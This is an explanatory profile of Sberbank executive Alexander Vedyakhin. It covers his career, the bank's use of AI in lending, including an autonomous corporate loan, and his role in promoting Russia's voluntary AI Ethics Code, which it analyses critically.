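# Alexander Vedyakhin: Career, AI Responsibilities at Sberbank and Public Views on AI

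## Who is Alexander Vedyakhin, and how did he rise at Sberbank?

Alexander Vedyakhin (Александр Ведяхин, born in Volgograd on 20 February 1977) is a Russian banker. Since June 2018 he has been First Deputy Chairman of the Executive Board (often called "first deputy CEO" in English) of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank, or Sber, is also one of the country's two main developers of AI models, alongside the internet company Yandex. Vedyakhin chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, the industry association that wrote Russia's AI ethics code. He trained as an economist and has worked for the Sberbank group since 1999, when he started in a provincial branch. He first became responsible for AI as part of his work on lending risk.

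Published profiles give different birth years for Vedyakhin. War & Sanctions' *VEDYAKHIN Aleksandr Aleksandrovich*, an entry in a database that Ukrainian military intelligence runs, gives 1970. OFAC (2022), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, recorded 1977. So did the British authorities, whose entry is copied on a Latvian registry site in Lursoft's *Aleksandr Aleksandrovich VEDYAKHIN*. The later year fits his schooling much better, since he would have finished his first degree at 21 rather than 28.

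### Sberbank and its two boards

"Sberbank" is short for the Russian for "savings bank", and household savings are still the base of its business. At the end of 2023 it held 43.9% of retail deposits and 55.9% of mortgage lending in Russia, according to its *Annual Report* for that year. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said it held about a third of all Russian bank assets. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Sberbank made a record profit of 1.7 trillion rubles (roughly $22 billion) in 2025 and had 110.7 million retail clients and 3.5 million corporate clients.

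The state owns 50% of the bank plus one share. The Finance Ministry holds this stake through the National Wealth Fund, a state reserve fund; the central bank held it when Vedyakhin took up his present post in 2018. Foreign sovereign funds, companies and private investors own the rest. According to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Approves Record $10Bln Dividend Payout* (2025), the ministry presses state-owned companies to pay out at least half their profits. Sberbank did so for 2024, paying 786.9 billion rubles, half of which went to the treasury. TASS, the state news agency, reported that the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, put the national budget's 2025 income from the group, including taxes and other contributions, at over 1.3 trillion rubles.

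Gref has run Sberbank since 2007. Before that he was Russia's minister of economic development and trade for seven years, according to ICC's conference biography, *Herman Gref*. He was still chief executive in September 2026, when he forecast another record profit in Reuters' *Russia's Sberbank targets record profits, warns of slowing consumption*. Sberbank says it grew from "a reliable bank" into a leader in digital banking, then into an "ecosystem" of financial and non-financial services, and now aims to become a "human-centric" company with AI as its main tool. Its business has indeed changed. In 2023 its branches handled 14.1 million parcels and sold 1.4 million cups of coffee. By then the group also had its own video-conferencing, personnel and cloud platforms, a subscription service with 10 million members, and GigaChat, its family of large language models (AI systems trained on large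 amounts of text to process and produce language).

Sberbank has two boards. The Supervisory Board sets strategy, oversees risk, and appoints or dismisses the members of the Executive Board. Shareholders elect it every year by cumulative voting, which lets them put all their votes on a few candidates, so a majority owner does not automatically fill every seat. In 2023 it had 14 members, including eight independent directors and two of the bank's managers, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, chaired it. The Executive Board runs the bank from day to day. Gref chairs it, divides the work among its members, and reports with them to the Supervisory Board every quarter on the bank's results and risks.

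Vedyakhin sits on Sberbank's Executive Board. Managers may also sit on the Supervisory Board, though they may not chair it, and Gref has been a member, which helps to explain the confusion in some profiles. *Alexander Aleksandrovich Vedyakhin*, a profile on the French financial site Zonebourse, includes supervisory seats at "Sberbank JSC" and "Sberbank Europe AG". Both names resemble the parent bank's but belong to subsidiaries, which the U.S. Treasury located in Ukraine and Austria.

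### Degrees and short courses

The fullest record of Vedyakhin's studies is ESG Congress' *Alexander Vedyakhin*, a biography on a conference website. He earned two honours degrees at Volgograd State Technical University, in economics in 1998 and in global economics in 1999. He became a Candidate of Economic Sciences in 2001.

Russia has two research degrees where most countries have one, and Vedyakhin's Candidate of Sciences is the lower of the two. It requires postgraduate study and a defended dissertation, and foreign universities generally treat it as equal to a PhD. The higher degree, Doctor of Sciences, usually takes many more years of published research. Zonebourse calls him "Dr. Vedyakhin" and credits him with a doctorate. This is defensible as a loose translation of "Candidate", but a Russian reader would take it to mean the higher degree, which the ESG Congress biography does not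 list. Zonebourse also places the degree at Volgograd State University, a different institution from the technical university; the ESG Congress biography names no university for it.

In 2010, while working in Ukraine, he completed an MBA in bank management at the Academy of National Economy, a Moscow institution under the Russian government. His later studies were non-degree executive training. He finished a programme that Sberbank ran jointly with London Business School in 2012, and attended programmes at Stanford's Graduate School of Business between 2016 and 2018.

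The last course on the list, "Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Machine Learning" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is the only AI training the biography records. His division at the bank already included an AI laboratory by then, so he seems to have first learned about AI as a manager and studied it afterwards.

### From a Volgograd branch to chief risk officer

Vedyakhin joined Sberbank in 1999 at branch No. 8621 in Volgograd as a senior cashier-controller, a counter job that involves handling cash and checking transactions. He completed his candidate's degree while working there, and by 2008 he was the branch's deputy manager.

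His next two jobs were abroad, each at a bank Sberbank had just bought. Sberbank acquired NRB-Ukraine, a small Ukrainian lender, at the end of 2007, and in 2008 Vedyakhin became First Deputy Chairman of the subsidiary's Executive Board. In 2012 Sberbank bought DenizBank in Turkey, and he went there as chief risk officer with a seat on the Executive Board. In 2015, after seven years in management at foreign subsidiaries, he moved to head office as a senior vice president of Sberbank and chief risk officer of the whole group.

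A chief risk officer is accountable for how much a bank could lose from risks such as unpaid loans, adverse market moves and system failures. Sberbank's risk service has the usual duties of identifying risks and estimating their size, setting limits, monitoring whether the business stays within them, and assessing whether the bank's capital would survive a bad scenario. It reports to managers every month and to the Supervisory Board at least once a quarter. The direct line to the board matters because the risk service restrains lending by people who are themselves managers.

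For a lender the largest of these risks is usually credit risk, the chance that borrowers will not pay. Banks commonly estimate it loan by loan, with a simple product:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed at the time

If a bank lends 1 million rubles to a borrower with a 2% chance of default, and would lose 45% of the debt in a default, its expected loss is 9,000 rubles. The interest on the loan has to cover that loss. If the true chance of default is 4%, the expected loss is 18,000 rubles, and a loan that looked profitable may not be.

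Machine learning came into banking early through the first term of that product. A large retail bank has records of millions of past loans, including facts about each borrower at the time of lending (income, debts, repayment history) and what happened afterwards. Learning algorithms need many examples with clear outcomes, and few other parts of a bank could supply so many. Banks had also used statistical scorecards for decades, so a better model could fit into the existing process for turning scores into decisions, and the improvement was easy to measure in money.

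Credit models can also be wrong, because a bank only sees how loans turn out for the people it lent to, so its records are a poor guide to the applicants it turned away. A model fitted to data from good years may also be inaccurate in a recession. Bankers call the danger of relying on a faulty model "model risk", and in 2023 a committee of Sberbank's Supervisory Board received reports on it. A chief risk officer in such a bank therefore has to both use AI models and guard against their errors.

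In the 2023 report, Gref wrote that AI was making all of Sberbank's retail lending decisions. Vedyakhin had left the risk post five years earlier, so the figure doesn't measure what he built himself. But his biography shows that the bank's AI Laboratory and its centre for data research were part of the risk division when he headed it from 2015 to 2018.

### The appointment of June 2018

The promotion came on 14 June 2018, as part of a wider change in Sberbank's leadership. Sberbank (2018) announced that Maxim Poletaev was leaving as First Deputy Chairman at his own request because he wanted a different work schedule. He stayed on as an adviser to Gref, in charge of several large projects, including the settlement over Agrokor, an indebted Croatian food and retail group. Alexander Bazarov, co-head of corporate and investment banking, gave up his seat on the Executive Board but kept his job.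 Vedyakhin was to join the board as First Deputy Chairman and Anatoly Popov as Deputy Chairman.

Both appointments required the consent of the central bank, which in 2018 was both Sberbank's regulator and its principal shareholder. ESG Congress dates Vedyakhin's membership of the Executive Board from the same month, so the consent evidently came quickly.

The promotion was steep. As a senior vice president he had not been on the Executive Board, and he joined it one rank above Popov, who entered at the same time. He also went from setting limits on lending as chief risk officer to overseeing much of the business whose risks he had managed. According to ESG Congress, his new duties included retail banking, corporate and investment banking, insurance, the branch network and the department for problem loans.

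Vedyakhin shares the title of first deputy to Gref with Kirill Tsaryov, who held it by the time of Sber's *Investor Day 2024* (2024). He owns very little of the bank. ESG Congress gives his stake as 0.000027% of the share capital, or about 6,200 shares, which would have been worth some 1.7 million rubles (less than $20,000) at the closing price for 2023.

### Honours and sanctions

The Russian state has decorated him several times. In 2016 he received the medal of the Order "For Merit to the Fatherland", second class, for his contribution to the banking system. The medal is a lower award than the order itself. He received a letter of gratitude from the president in 2018 and the Order of Alexander Nevsky in 2021.

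On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sanctioned Vedyakhin. OFAC blocked any property he had under US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with him. Its legal ground was that he was a leader or senior executive of the Russian government, a category it applied that day to managers of state-owned banks as well as to officials. It did not accuse him of any particular act. He was the only Sberbank manager among the ten people in the notice. The U.S. Treasury grouped him with two executives of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, under the heading "Financial Sector Elites".

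The measures against Vedyakhin were harsher in one respect than those against Sberbank, whose assets the Treasury did not immediately freeze. It froze VTB's assets at once, but it ordered American banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts (which foreign banks use to make payments in dollars) within 30 days and refuse its transactions. It also restricted Sberbank's ability to raise money on US markets.

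Britain followed on 24 March 2022 with an asset freeze and a travel ban, citing his role at Sberbank and his close association with it. Ministers used an urgent procedure that lets them act on the basis of an ally's sanctions, in this case Canada's. A year later, according to Lursoft's copy of the sanctions entry, they added a ban on creating or managing trusts on his behalf.

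## What does he oversee in Sber's AI work?

Vedyakhin oversees lending, especially to companies, which is one of the oldest and most profitable uses of AI at Sber. He has also supervised the bank's AI Laboratory and its data-science unit. He is a senior banker whose business depends heavily on AI, and he often speaks for Sber on the subject. Calling him "head of AI" would be misleading, because other managers run the technology division and build GigaChat.

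### A remit that began in risk management

Vedyakhin first became responsible for AI as chief risk officer, when the AI Laboratory was part of his division. The laboratory later released LightAutoML, free software that automates much of the work of building predictive models from tables of data, such as those used for credit scoring.

He kept his AI responsibilities after his promotion in June 2018. An undated biography on the website of ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, lists ten units under his supervision, including the banking businesses he took on that year. Only two of the ten, the AI Laboratory and a division that develops data science skills, do AI work as such. The others are businesses, such as retail and corporate banking, or administrative units, including a department for the bank's processes and its in-house version of lean management.

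An executive at Sberbank can supervise a unit that someone else runs. In 2018, for example, the bank merged its corporate and investment banking divisions and put Anatoly Popov in charge of the combined business, while Vedyakhin continued to oversee corporate banking from one level above.

The list is probably out of date. Vedyakhin now shares his rank with Kirill Tsaryov, and his speeches in 2026 were mostly about business clients. At the bank's investor day on 12 November, he said it held 32.4% of the corporate lending market (Баратаев, 2026, *«Сбер» сообщил о доле в 32,4% на рынке кредитования компаний*). He clearly still oversees corporate lending, but it is less certain that the AI Laboratory still reports to him.

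### Who runs the technology

Kirill Menshov, a senior vice president, heads the Technology division. In a June 2026 interview with Коммерсантъ, *«Мы активно переходим на агентное кодирование»* (2026), he discussed the bank's move to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and the use of AI agents to write its software. AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction.

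GigaChat has a separate history from the credit models. Sber's engineers began training Russian-language models called ruGPT-3 in 2020, following the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sber opened GigaChat to invited testers. In 2025, Andrey Belevtsev, a senior vice president in charge of another division, Technological Development, usually presented new versions. By July 2026, Sber was exhibiting GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in China. Vedyakhin promoted the bank's AI at the same event, but this doesn't show that he led its development.

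Herman Gref, who assigns responsibilities on the Executive Board, announces the targets and financial results for AI across the whole bank. Some of his targets for lending differ from Vedyakhin's.

### How AI enters a lending decision

Lenders' systems generally follow the same steps, whichever model they use. A company applies for a loan, stating the amount, purpose and term. Software then collects data about the company, such as financial statements, court records and credit history. If the company already banks with the lender, the software can also use the payments passing through its accounts. This payment data is especially useful because it is current, while annual financial statements may be more than a year old by the time a banker reads them.

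A model turns the data into a probability of default, usually over the next 12 months. The bank uses this estimate to set a price. For the borrower described above with a 2% chance of default, the expected loss was 0.9% of the loan, and the bank might build up the interest rate like this:

15% cost of funds + 1% running costs + 0.9% expected loss + 1.1% return on capital = 18%

With a 4% probability of default, the same calculation gives 18.9%. A bank can't cover every risk by charging more, though, because a higher rate makes the payments harder to meet and so default more likely. Above some level of risk, the bank refuses the loan.

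The limit depends on what the borrower can repay. If a company has 30 million rubles a year available for debt payments, and the bank wants this income to exceed the payments by 30%, the company can pay about 23 million rubles a year. At 18% interest, three equal annual payments of that size would repay a loan of about 50 million rubles.

Software or a credit officer then decides whether to approve the loan. A bank can let software approve applications below one level of risk, reject those above another, and send the rest to an officer. It can also send an officer all loans over a certain size, or all applications with missing or contradictory data. In the most cautious arrangement, the model only supplies a score and an officer makes every decision. "Lending with AI" can describe any of these arrangements, so figures for it are hard to interpret unless the term is defined.

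Consumer loans are the easiest to automate because they are numerous and have standard terms. Large companies are few and seldom default, so there is little data to train a model on. They also negotiate their own collateral and conditions, and one bad loan to such a company can cost as much as thousands of bad consumer loans.

### The autonomous loan of 2025

Sber says it made Russia's first fully autonomous loan to a corporate client at the end of 2025. Vedyakhin described the loan to the Chinese outlet iFeng in July 2026, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. *В ближайшие 5–10 лет ИИ станет цифровым исполнителем сложных задач* (2026), published by the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N, reports that no bank employee took part between the application and the decision. NewsProm.Ru's *Сбер* (2026), based on another interview he gave at the conference, adds that an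 AI agent made the decision. Both articles give the bank's own account.

The agent handled the steps above from the application up to the approval. Sber's description doesn't cover signing the contract, paying out the money, checking that the borrower keeps to the conditions or collecting the debt. People at the bank also had to decide beforehand which applications an agent could handle and how much risk it could accept.

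Neither account includes the borrower's name, the amount or the interest rate, so it's unclear how hard the decision was. A small credit line for a long-standing client with all its accounts at Sberbank would be much easier to assess than a loan to build a factory. A single loan also can't show whether the agent has good judgment. If borrowers like this one default 2% of the time, a lender who approved them at random would still usually be repaid. Comparing the agent with human credit officers would take hundreds or thousands of loans and several years of repayments.

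The loan shows that Sber was willing to remove employees from one corporate decision. For 2026, it planned to do the same for up to half of its deals with medium-sized and large businesses. Vedyakhin repeated this aim in July. He also said that people would still make strategic and expensive decisions, with an agent preparing the reasoning for them.

By September Gref had cited a higher figure, saying the bank planned to issue 75% of loans to legal entities and 100% of loans to individuals using AI, without human involvement, by the start of 2027, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Сбер планирует выдавать кредиты физлицам только через ИИ с 2027 года*. This target may not be more ambitious than Vedyakhin's, because "legal entities" includes small firms, whose loans are smaller, more alike and easier to automate. They may also have counted differently, since Vedyakhin spoke of deals and Gref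 of loans.

Progress towards either target is hard to judge. In July Vedyakhin put the share of truly autonomous processes, in which an agent acts without human control, at a few per cent, according to В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026). The wording leaves it unclear whether he meant Sber or the whole Russian financial sector. If he meant Sber, the bank had a lot left to do in five months. In November he reported how much Sber had lent to businesses with the help of AI, but that figure doesn't show what share of deals were completed without staff.

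Sber's statements about retail loans are also difficult to reconcile. Gref wrote in the 2023 annual report that AI made all retail lending decisions. In June 2026 Vedyakhin said that AI approved the overwhelming majority of loans, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер* (2026), though he may have been including loans to companies. In July he said that Sber issued all loans to individuals automatically. Yet in September Gref still described reaching 100% as a plan for the following year. A possible explanation is that AI makes every lending decision while employees still handle another part of the process, such as checking documents.

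### What the 2026 figures measure

In July 2026, Vedyakhin said that AI helped to assess corporate borrowers whose loans from Sber totalled 5 trillion rubles (about $64 billion at the time). At the investor day in November, he said the bank had used AI in issuing about 8 trillion rubles of corporate loans.

The July and November figures measure different things, so the 60% difference between them does not show how much lending grew in those four months. The July figure is the debt of a group of borrowers, and AI may have played only a small part in assessing them. The November figure is the total of loans issued, over a period that Sber did not specify. If a company borrows and repays 10 million rubles three times, it adds 30 million to the total issued but never owes more than 10 million. The range of clients in the November figure is also uncertain. *Александр Ведяхин рассказал о новых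 возможностях ИИ для решения задач предпринимателей* (Башинформ, 2026) refers to "large and largest" businesses, while *ИИ в кредитовании бизнеса. Сбер раскрыл результаты* (Девятова, 2026) also includes medium-sized ones.

Neither figure measures the quality of the decisions. To show that, Sber would have to publish default rates for AI-approved loans and comparable loans approved by its employees.

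Sber also had more than 1,000 agents for its own work by September 2026, according to *Александр Ведяхин* (2026) on the Nizhny Novgorod site В городе N. Some compare suppliers' offers, negotiate and complete purchases without an employee. The number of agents is a weak measure of how much work they do, because an agent can be anything from a tool that fills in one form to a system that manages a whole purchase.

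The best-known claim about these agents is that they save employees "up to 81.5%" of their working time. Sber has applied this figure to two groups. In July Vedyakhin said it came from projects at companies using GigaCowork, a Sber platform where staff describe a procedure in ordinary language and agents carry out the routine steps. He said the same projects sped up document processing by 80% and report preparation by 70%. In September Sber gave the 81.5% figure for its own staff.

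Some of the savings may be real, but the figure is not credible as an average for the bank's employees, because it would mean they could do a week's work in less than a day. "Up to" suggests that it is the best result among several projects, probably for a particular kind of task.

Vedyakhin's corporate clients are starting to get agents too. Assistants in Sber's online bank can analyse a business's data, check a trading partner and prepare a payment. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Sber demonstrated a pilot in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent arranged a purchase of industrial equipment, from request to payment, in less than a minute. Sber's account of the pilot doesn't cover how the agents would handle a dispute or a faulty delivery. In the headline of an interview published on 26 November, Ведомости's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), Vedyakhin said that AI agents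 could soon become familiar participants in transactions, especially corporate ones.

### What Sber spends and earns

Sber's chief financial officer, Taras Skvortsov, said the bank spent about 100 billion rubles ($1.15 billion) on AI research and development in 2024 (Chugueva and Zhang, 2026, *Customer-oriented approach vital in AI-driven economy, says Sberbank CFO*). That was roughly 6% of its profit for the year. He said it planned to invest 350 billion rubles "by 2026", which could mean that year's budget or a total over several years. The main uses were GigaChat, personalised financial services, credit risk assessment and cutting operating costs.

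Gref says that Sber fully recoups its spending on AI. At the investor day, he said the bank had earned about 1.5 trillion rubles from AI over three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). That averages about 500 billion a year, almost a third of Sberbank's record profit in 2025. These earnings are difficult to estimate because the bank has to guess how it would have performed without AI, and the result depends on whether the alternative is an older statistical model or no model at all.

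Gref added that generative AI did not yet pay for itself, at Sber or at any other company developing it. The 1.5 trillion therefore came mainly from other kinds of AI, and much of it likely came from credit models. AI already makes money in the business Vedyakhin oversees, although GigaChat gets more public attention.

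## What is his role in the AI Alliance, and what does its ethics code ask?

Vedyakhin chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies that agree on positions about AI and present them to the government. Its AI Ethics Code, which companies first signed on 26 October 2021, asks the people who build and use AI to supervise it and answer for its effects. Signing is voluntary, and the code sets no penalty for breaking it. Vedyakhin has publicly promoted the code since the day it was first signed, while Andrey Neznamov, another Sberbank manager, leads the work of applying it.

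### The Alliance and its ties to the state

Six organisations agreed to form the Alliance in November 2019: Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil producer Gazprom Neft and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund. The same six were still its members three years later, according to the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. By March 2025 it had 17 member companies, and its industry clubs included more than 100 organisations, Vedyakhin said in an announcement (AI Alliance, 2025). Newer members include T-Technologies, the owner of T-Bank, which competes with Sberbank and has its own language models.

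Companies use the clubs, which cover finance, farming, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and construction, to agree on common ways of applying AI. The Alliance also develops MERA, a family of tests for comparing AI models, and in November 2026 it announced a working group with Alfa-Bank on model risk, according to Ведомости. In July Vedyakhin told the Chinese outlet Sina Finance that the Alliance was working on a common method for measuring AI's financial effect, the AI Alliance (2026) reported. If Sber applied such a method and published its calculations, outsiders could check claims like Gref's figure of 1.5 trillion rubles.

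Vedyakhin was chairman of the Alliance's supervisory board by March 2025, but it is unclear when he took the post. The Alliance's 2021 and 2022 announcements give only his title at the bank. The board approves the director, who runs the Alliance's projects. According to Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, the board has also included Alexander Krainov, AI development director at Yandex, Sber's main rival in AI.

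The Alliance is close to the government. The state controls three of its six founders. Valeria Vorobyova, whom the board approved as director in 2025, came from the economy ministry, where her department had overseen the national AI strategy. In July 2026 Vedyakhin said that heads of member companies sat on the president's AI task force and led its key working groups. He also said that the Alliance had played an important part in drafting Russia's AI bill by presenting a joint position for business. Russia adopted the law that summer. The Alliance had access to the people who wrote it, but Vedyakhin's account doesn't show which provisions the Alliance changed.

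Vedyakhin has also held posts with the Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a state-backed technology centre near Moscow; the FinTech Association, which the central bank and large financial companies set up to develop shared technology; and a government working group on AI research centres. It is uncertain when he held these posts and whether he still does.

### How the code was written

In December 2020 Vladimir Putin called for a moral and ethical code for AI, and said that business and the profession should help write it. The code was finished ten months later. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* names the AI Alliance, the economy ministry and the government's Analytical Center, a research body, as its authors. The Alliance described the two state bodies as supporters, together with the Presidential Administration. The six Alliance members signed the code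 in Moscow with others, including the state nuclear company Rosatom and the telecoms company Rostelecom. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko was present.

At the signing, Vedyakhin said that AI had some independence in its decisions and that "it is not always obvious how exactly those decisions are made". He therefore saw the common task as building trust in the technology, which he thought impossible without rules for its ethical use. He expected more trust to help the Russian AI industry grow. His case for the code was partly commercial, which makes sense for a bank that wants customers to accept automated decisions.

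He said that Sberbank had "considerably contributed" to the text but didn't describe any role of his own. Neznamov headed the Alliance's working group on regulation, according to an early version of the website for the Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, and he chairs the commission that applies the code. Vedyakhin has mostly represented it in public. At AI Journey in 2022, as 12 more organisations joined, he called the Alliance "the most important platform for open dialogue between market representatives".

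### What the text covers

The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* applies only to civilian AI, and only to ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations don't already cover. Its scope therefore narrows whenever parliament or a ministry regulates another of these questions. Within these limits, it covers almost everyone involved with AI in Russia, including foreign companies, developers, customers, data suppliers and the officials who regulate the technology.

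The code's first principle is that AI should serve people's interests and rights. Developers should preserve human free will and consider whether a system could damage people's mental abilities. They should put more effort into ethics where the risk is greater, protect personal data, and never let a system be used to deliberately harm people, property or the environment. The code encourages them to tell users when they are dealing with AI that affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction. The use of "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities, should be under state control.

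Under the code, signatories should use AI only for its stated purpose, compare systems by the same methods, and warn each other of critical security flaws. They should also give users truthful information about a system's limits and possible harms.

The code's section on discrimination, which matters for a lender, asks signatories to check that their data and algorithms do not "intentionally discriminate". Most unfairness in credit models, however, is unintended. For example, a model that never receives applicants' ethnicity may still score one ethnic group lower because it uses their home districts and the group lives mostly in a few of them. The code encourages companies to build tools that find such effects, but it does not ask them to check every model for them. It also exempts different treatment of user groups if the company has openly declared the rules for it.

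### Supervision, responsibility and the autonomous loan

Sber's autonomous corporate loan of 2025 is a good test of the AI Alliance code's clauses on human control. Under clause 3.1, signatories should provide "comprehensive" human supervision to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, for example by keeping a record of the system's work. They should also make it possible for a person to cancel its decisions and/or prevent it from making socially and legally significant ones, "where reasonably applicable".

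Approving a loan is legally significant because it commits the bank to lend and leads to a debt that a court can enforce. But the wording "and (or)" means either safeguard is enough, so Sber would comply if an employee could have cancelled the approval before the bank paid out the loan. It is unclear from Sber's published accounts of the loan whether anyone had that power.

If nobody did, Sber could still argue that a manual check was not "reasonably applicable" to a process designed to work without staff. Ludmila Bogatyreva of the Russian agency Polylog criticised this phrase in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions* in August 2022, asking what its criteria were and saying that the market needed clearer and more specific rules. The loan supports her criticism, since whether it breached the code could depend on how a reader interprets that phrase.

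Clause 3.2 is easier to meet. It forbids signatories to hand responsibility for a decision to an AI system, but a company can hold that responsibility. Sber lent its own money and bears the loss if the borrower fails to pay, so it can satisfy the clause without naming an individual. The code also encourages companies to settle who is responsible at each stage. If an AI system autonomously approved a series of bad loans, that might be the developers of the model, the staff who set its limits or the manager who allowed it to operate without human approval.

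Chernyshenko stated the rule more simply in September 2026. RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human must stay responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. This fits a credit officer who reads a model's score and then decides. No officer decided on the autonomous loan, so the last human decision was the earlier one to let the agent approve loans.

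Vedyakhin calls his approach to AI agents "controlled autonomy". In a July 2026 interview that the AI Alliance published, he said that an error in issuing a loan costs far more than one in booking tickets. He wanted agents to be shown reliable on routine tasks before they were used in critical infrastructure. Under the same approach, a lender would start with small, standard loans and wait for evidence on defaults. The ethics code doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so each company decides.

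A second voluntary code, from the Bank of Russia, recommends that banks tell clients about their use of AI and, in some cases, let clients refuse to deal with it, NewsProm.Ru reported in August 2026. If the right to refuse covered personal loans, employees would have to handle applications from clients who opted out, which would be hard to reconcile with Gref's plan to issue all such loans without human involvement.

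### What happens when a signatory breaks it

The code has no fines and no procedure for expelling a signatory. A company that breaks it faces consequences only if it has also broken a law or a contract, or if its reputation suffers. However, under the code, officials may consider membership and compliance when they give support to companies, so a signatory with a bad record could in principle lose out on a grant.

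Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer, if possible within two months of joining. The officer is responsible for applying the code in the company and can set up an internal commission for disputed cases. A national Commission considers applications to join and keeps the public register of signatories. One of its working groups is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. The public can report unethical uses of AI to the Commission through the website of the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, and the Commission replies.

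Signatories' representatives elect the Commission, which includes academics, lawyers, and people from Yandex and other companies. They re-elected Neznamov as chairman in July 2024. A complaint about one of Sber's loans would therefore go to a body headed by a Sber manager, and the association whose board Vedyakhin chairs provides its secretariat. The code doesn't require members to step aside in such a case, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to judge their own industry.

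On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS that the declaration needed to be followed by working procedures in companies and government, and that codes would hardly improve anyone's life unless people applied them. But she saw self-regulation as a useful stage before the state made rules.

At the Commission's meeting in July 2024, speakers argued that soft regulation let Russian AI develop quickly, especially compared with countries that had strict rules, according to AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). This was the closest the Alliance came to answering Serebryanikova, but it is an argument against binding law, and her point was about whether companies would follow the voluntary rules they had already accepted. A better reply would give the results of the working group on compliance, with examples of companies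 that had changed a product because of the code.

The Commission has at least issued recommendations on self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations. At AI Journey in December 2024, it presented a white paper on more than 40 ethical questions, including data privacy, autonomous decisions and responsibility for the use of AI. The paper is based on research, international documents, surveys and problems that signatories had reported. The AI Alliance (2024) explained that the paper was not meant to give definitive answers, so it does little to settle what "reasonably applicable" means.

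Ведомости wrote in October 2026 that the Commission maintains "soft law" that adapts to new technology faster than legislation does. This speed is an advantage for questions such as how to label a chatbot. It matters less for lending, where the harm from a wrong decision is clearer and a rejected applicant may need someone to appeal to.

### Signatories and sector codes

About 30 organisations had joined by the end of 2021, and 113 by AI Journey in November 2022. The Commission counted more than 380 from 21 jurisdictions in July 2024, although a headline on the code's website put the total above 400 around then. In September, 423 organisations signed at a single technology congress, bringing the total to 820, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). Because more than half of the signatories had joined at one event, the jump is little indication of how many companies had changed their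 practices.

Vedyakhin said in March 2025 that over 850 organisations had joined the code. Later that year 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at the same time, and AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) put the total at more than 900, including over 80 foreign companies. By April 2026 the website's counter stood at 1,294. All these totals mix businesses with universities, associations and other bodies, and count a small consultancy the same as Sberbank. They are a fair measure of how widely the Alliance has promoted the code.

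Medicine has gone furthest in developing its own AI rules. The Alliance presented an ethics code for AI in healthcare in April 2025, and in June 2026 it published the first draft of a consolidated version with the Health Ministry. Under this draft, doctors keep the leading role in clinical decisions and patients are told when AI is involved, according to AI Alliance's *At the conference “Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations* (2026). These provisions are more definite than the general code's clause on supervision. The Alliance planned to finish the text in August 2026, after public discussion. In April 2026, the Commission's website listed a working group to form a position on education, but no separate code for it.

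### AI Journey as an international venue

Vedyakhin has also tried to bring the Alliance's work into international discussions of AI. On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he proposed that world and regional organisations, including expert groups under the United Nations, hold meetings at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow. В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин предложил использовать конференцию AI Journey как международную площадку* (2026) quotes him as calling the conference a potentially ideal place for such meetings. During the same visit he told the Chinese outlet Sina that Russia and China were aligning their approaches to standards for the accountability and security of AI, according to AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026).

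The conference already hosts one international body, the AI Alliance Network, though the Alliance helped to create it. The network links AI associations and research centres, and it met there in November 2025. It had added 11 members that year and included 28 organisations from 21 countries, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025). Neznamov is the network's secretary general. A UN group would be a larger step because it would include people from countries with no ties to the Alliance, some of which have sanctioned Sberbank, Vedyakhin or both.

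AI Journey 2026 ran from 26 to 28 November. *AI Journey — 2026 в Москве. Международная конференция по ИИ открылась* (Нечаев, 2026) reports that Putin took part on the first day and that the programme had more than 30 speakers from China, India, Brazil and other countries. Vedyakhin used the conference to discuss a shared space where BRICS+ countries, including these three, could exchange examples of AI in use, according to *Vedyakhin Assesses Prospects for Exporting Russian AI Solutions to BRICS Countries* (BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform). It is unclear whether any UN group took up his offer.

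## What does he say about AI risks, regulation and national models?

Vedyakhin wants AI agents to make more decisions on their own, starting where mistakes do little harm. He opposes bans on AI development but wants clearer rules on responsibility, and he thinks every independent country needs its own large language model. These positions suit Sber, which builds agents and sells GigaChat. Some of his arguments are still good, but others conflict with his other statements.

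### Autonomy and responsibility

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Vedyakhin said that technology no longer held AI agents back, because almost anyone could now set one up by describing a task in ordinary language. В городе N quoted him as saying that the barrier was "fear of responsibility", along with laws and risk controls that had not kept up. He wanted companies and governments to develop controls, explainable decisions and regulation at the same time, rather than slow the technology down.

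The argument is plausible for a bank. If nobody knows whether the developer, the bank or an individual manager would pay for an agent's mistake, a cautious manager will keep an employee in charge. But managers may also fear responsibility because the agents make too many mistakes. In that case, the technology is still the barrier. Clear liability rules could even slow adoption, since companies would know which losses they had to cover.

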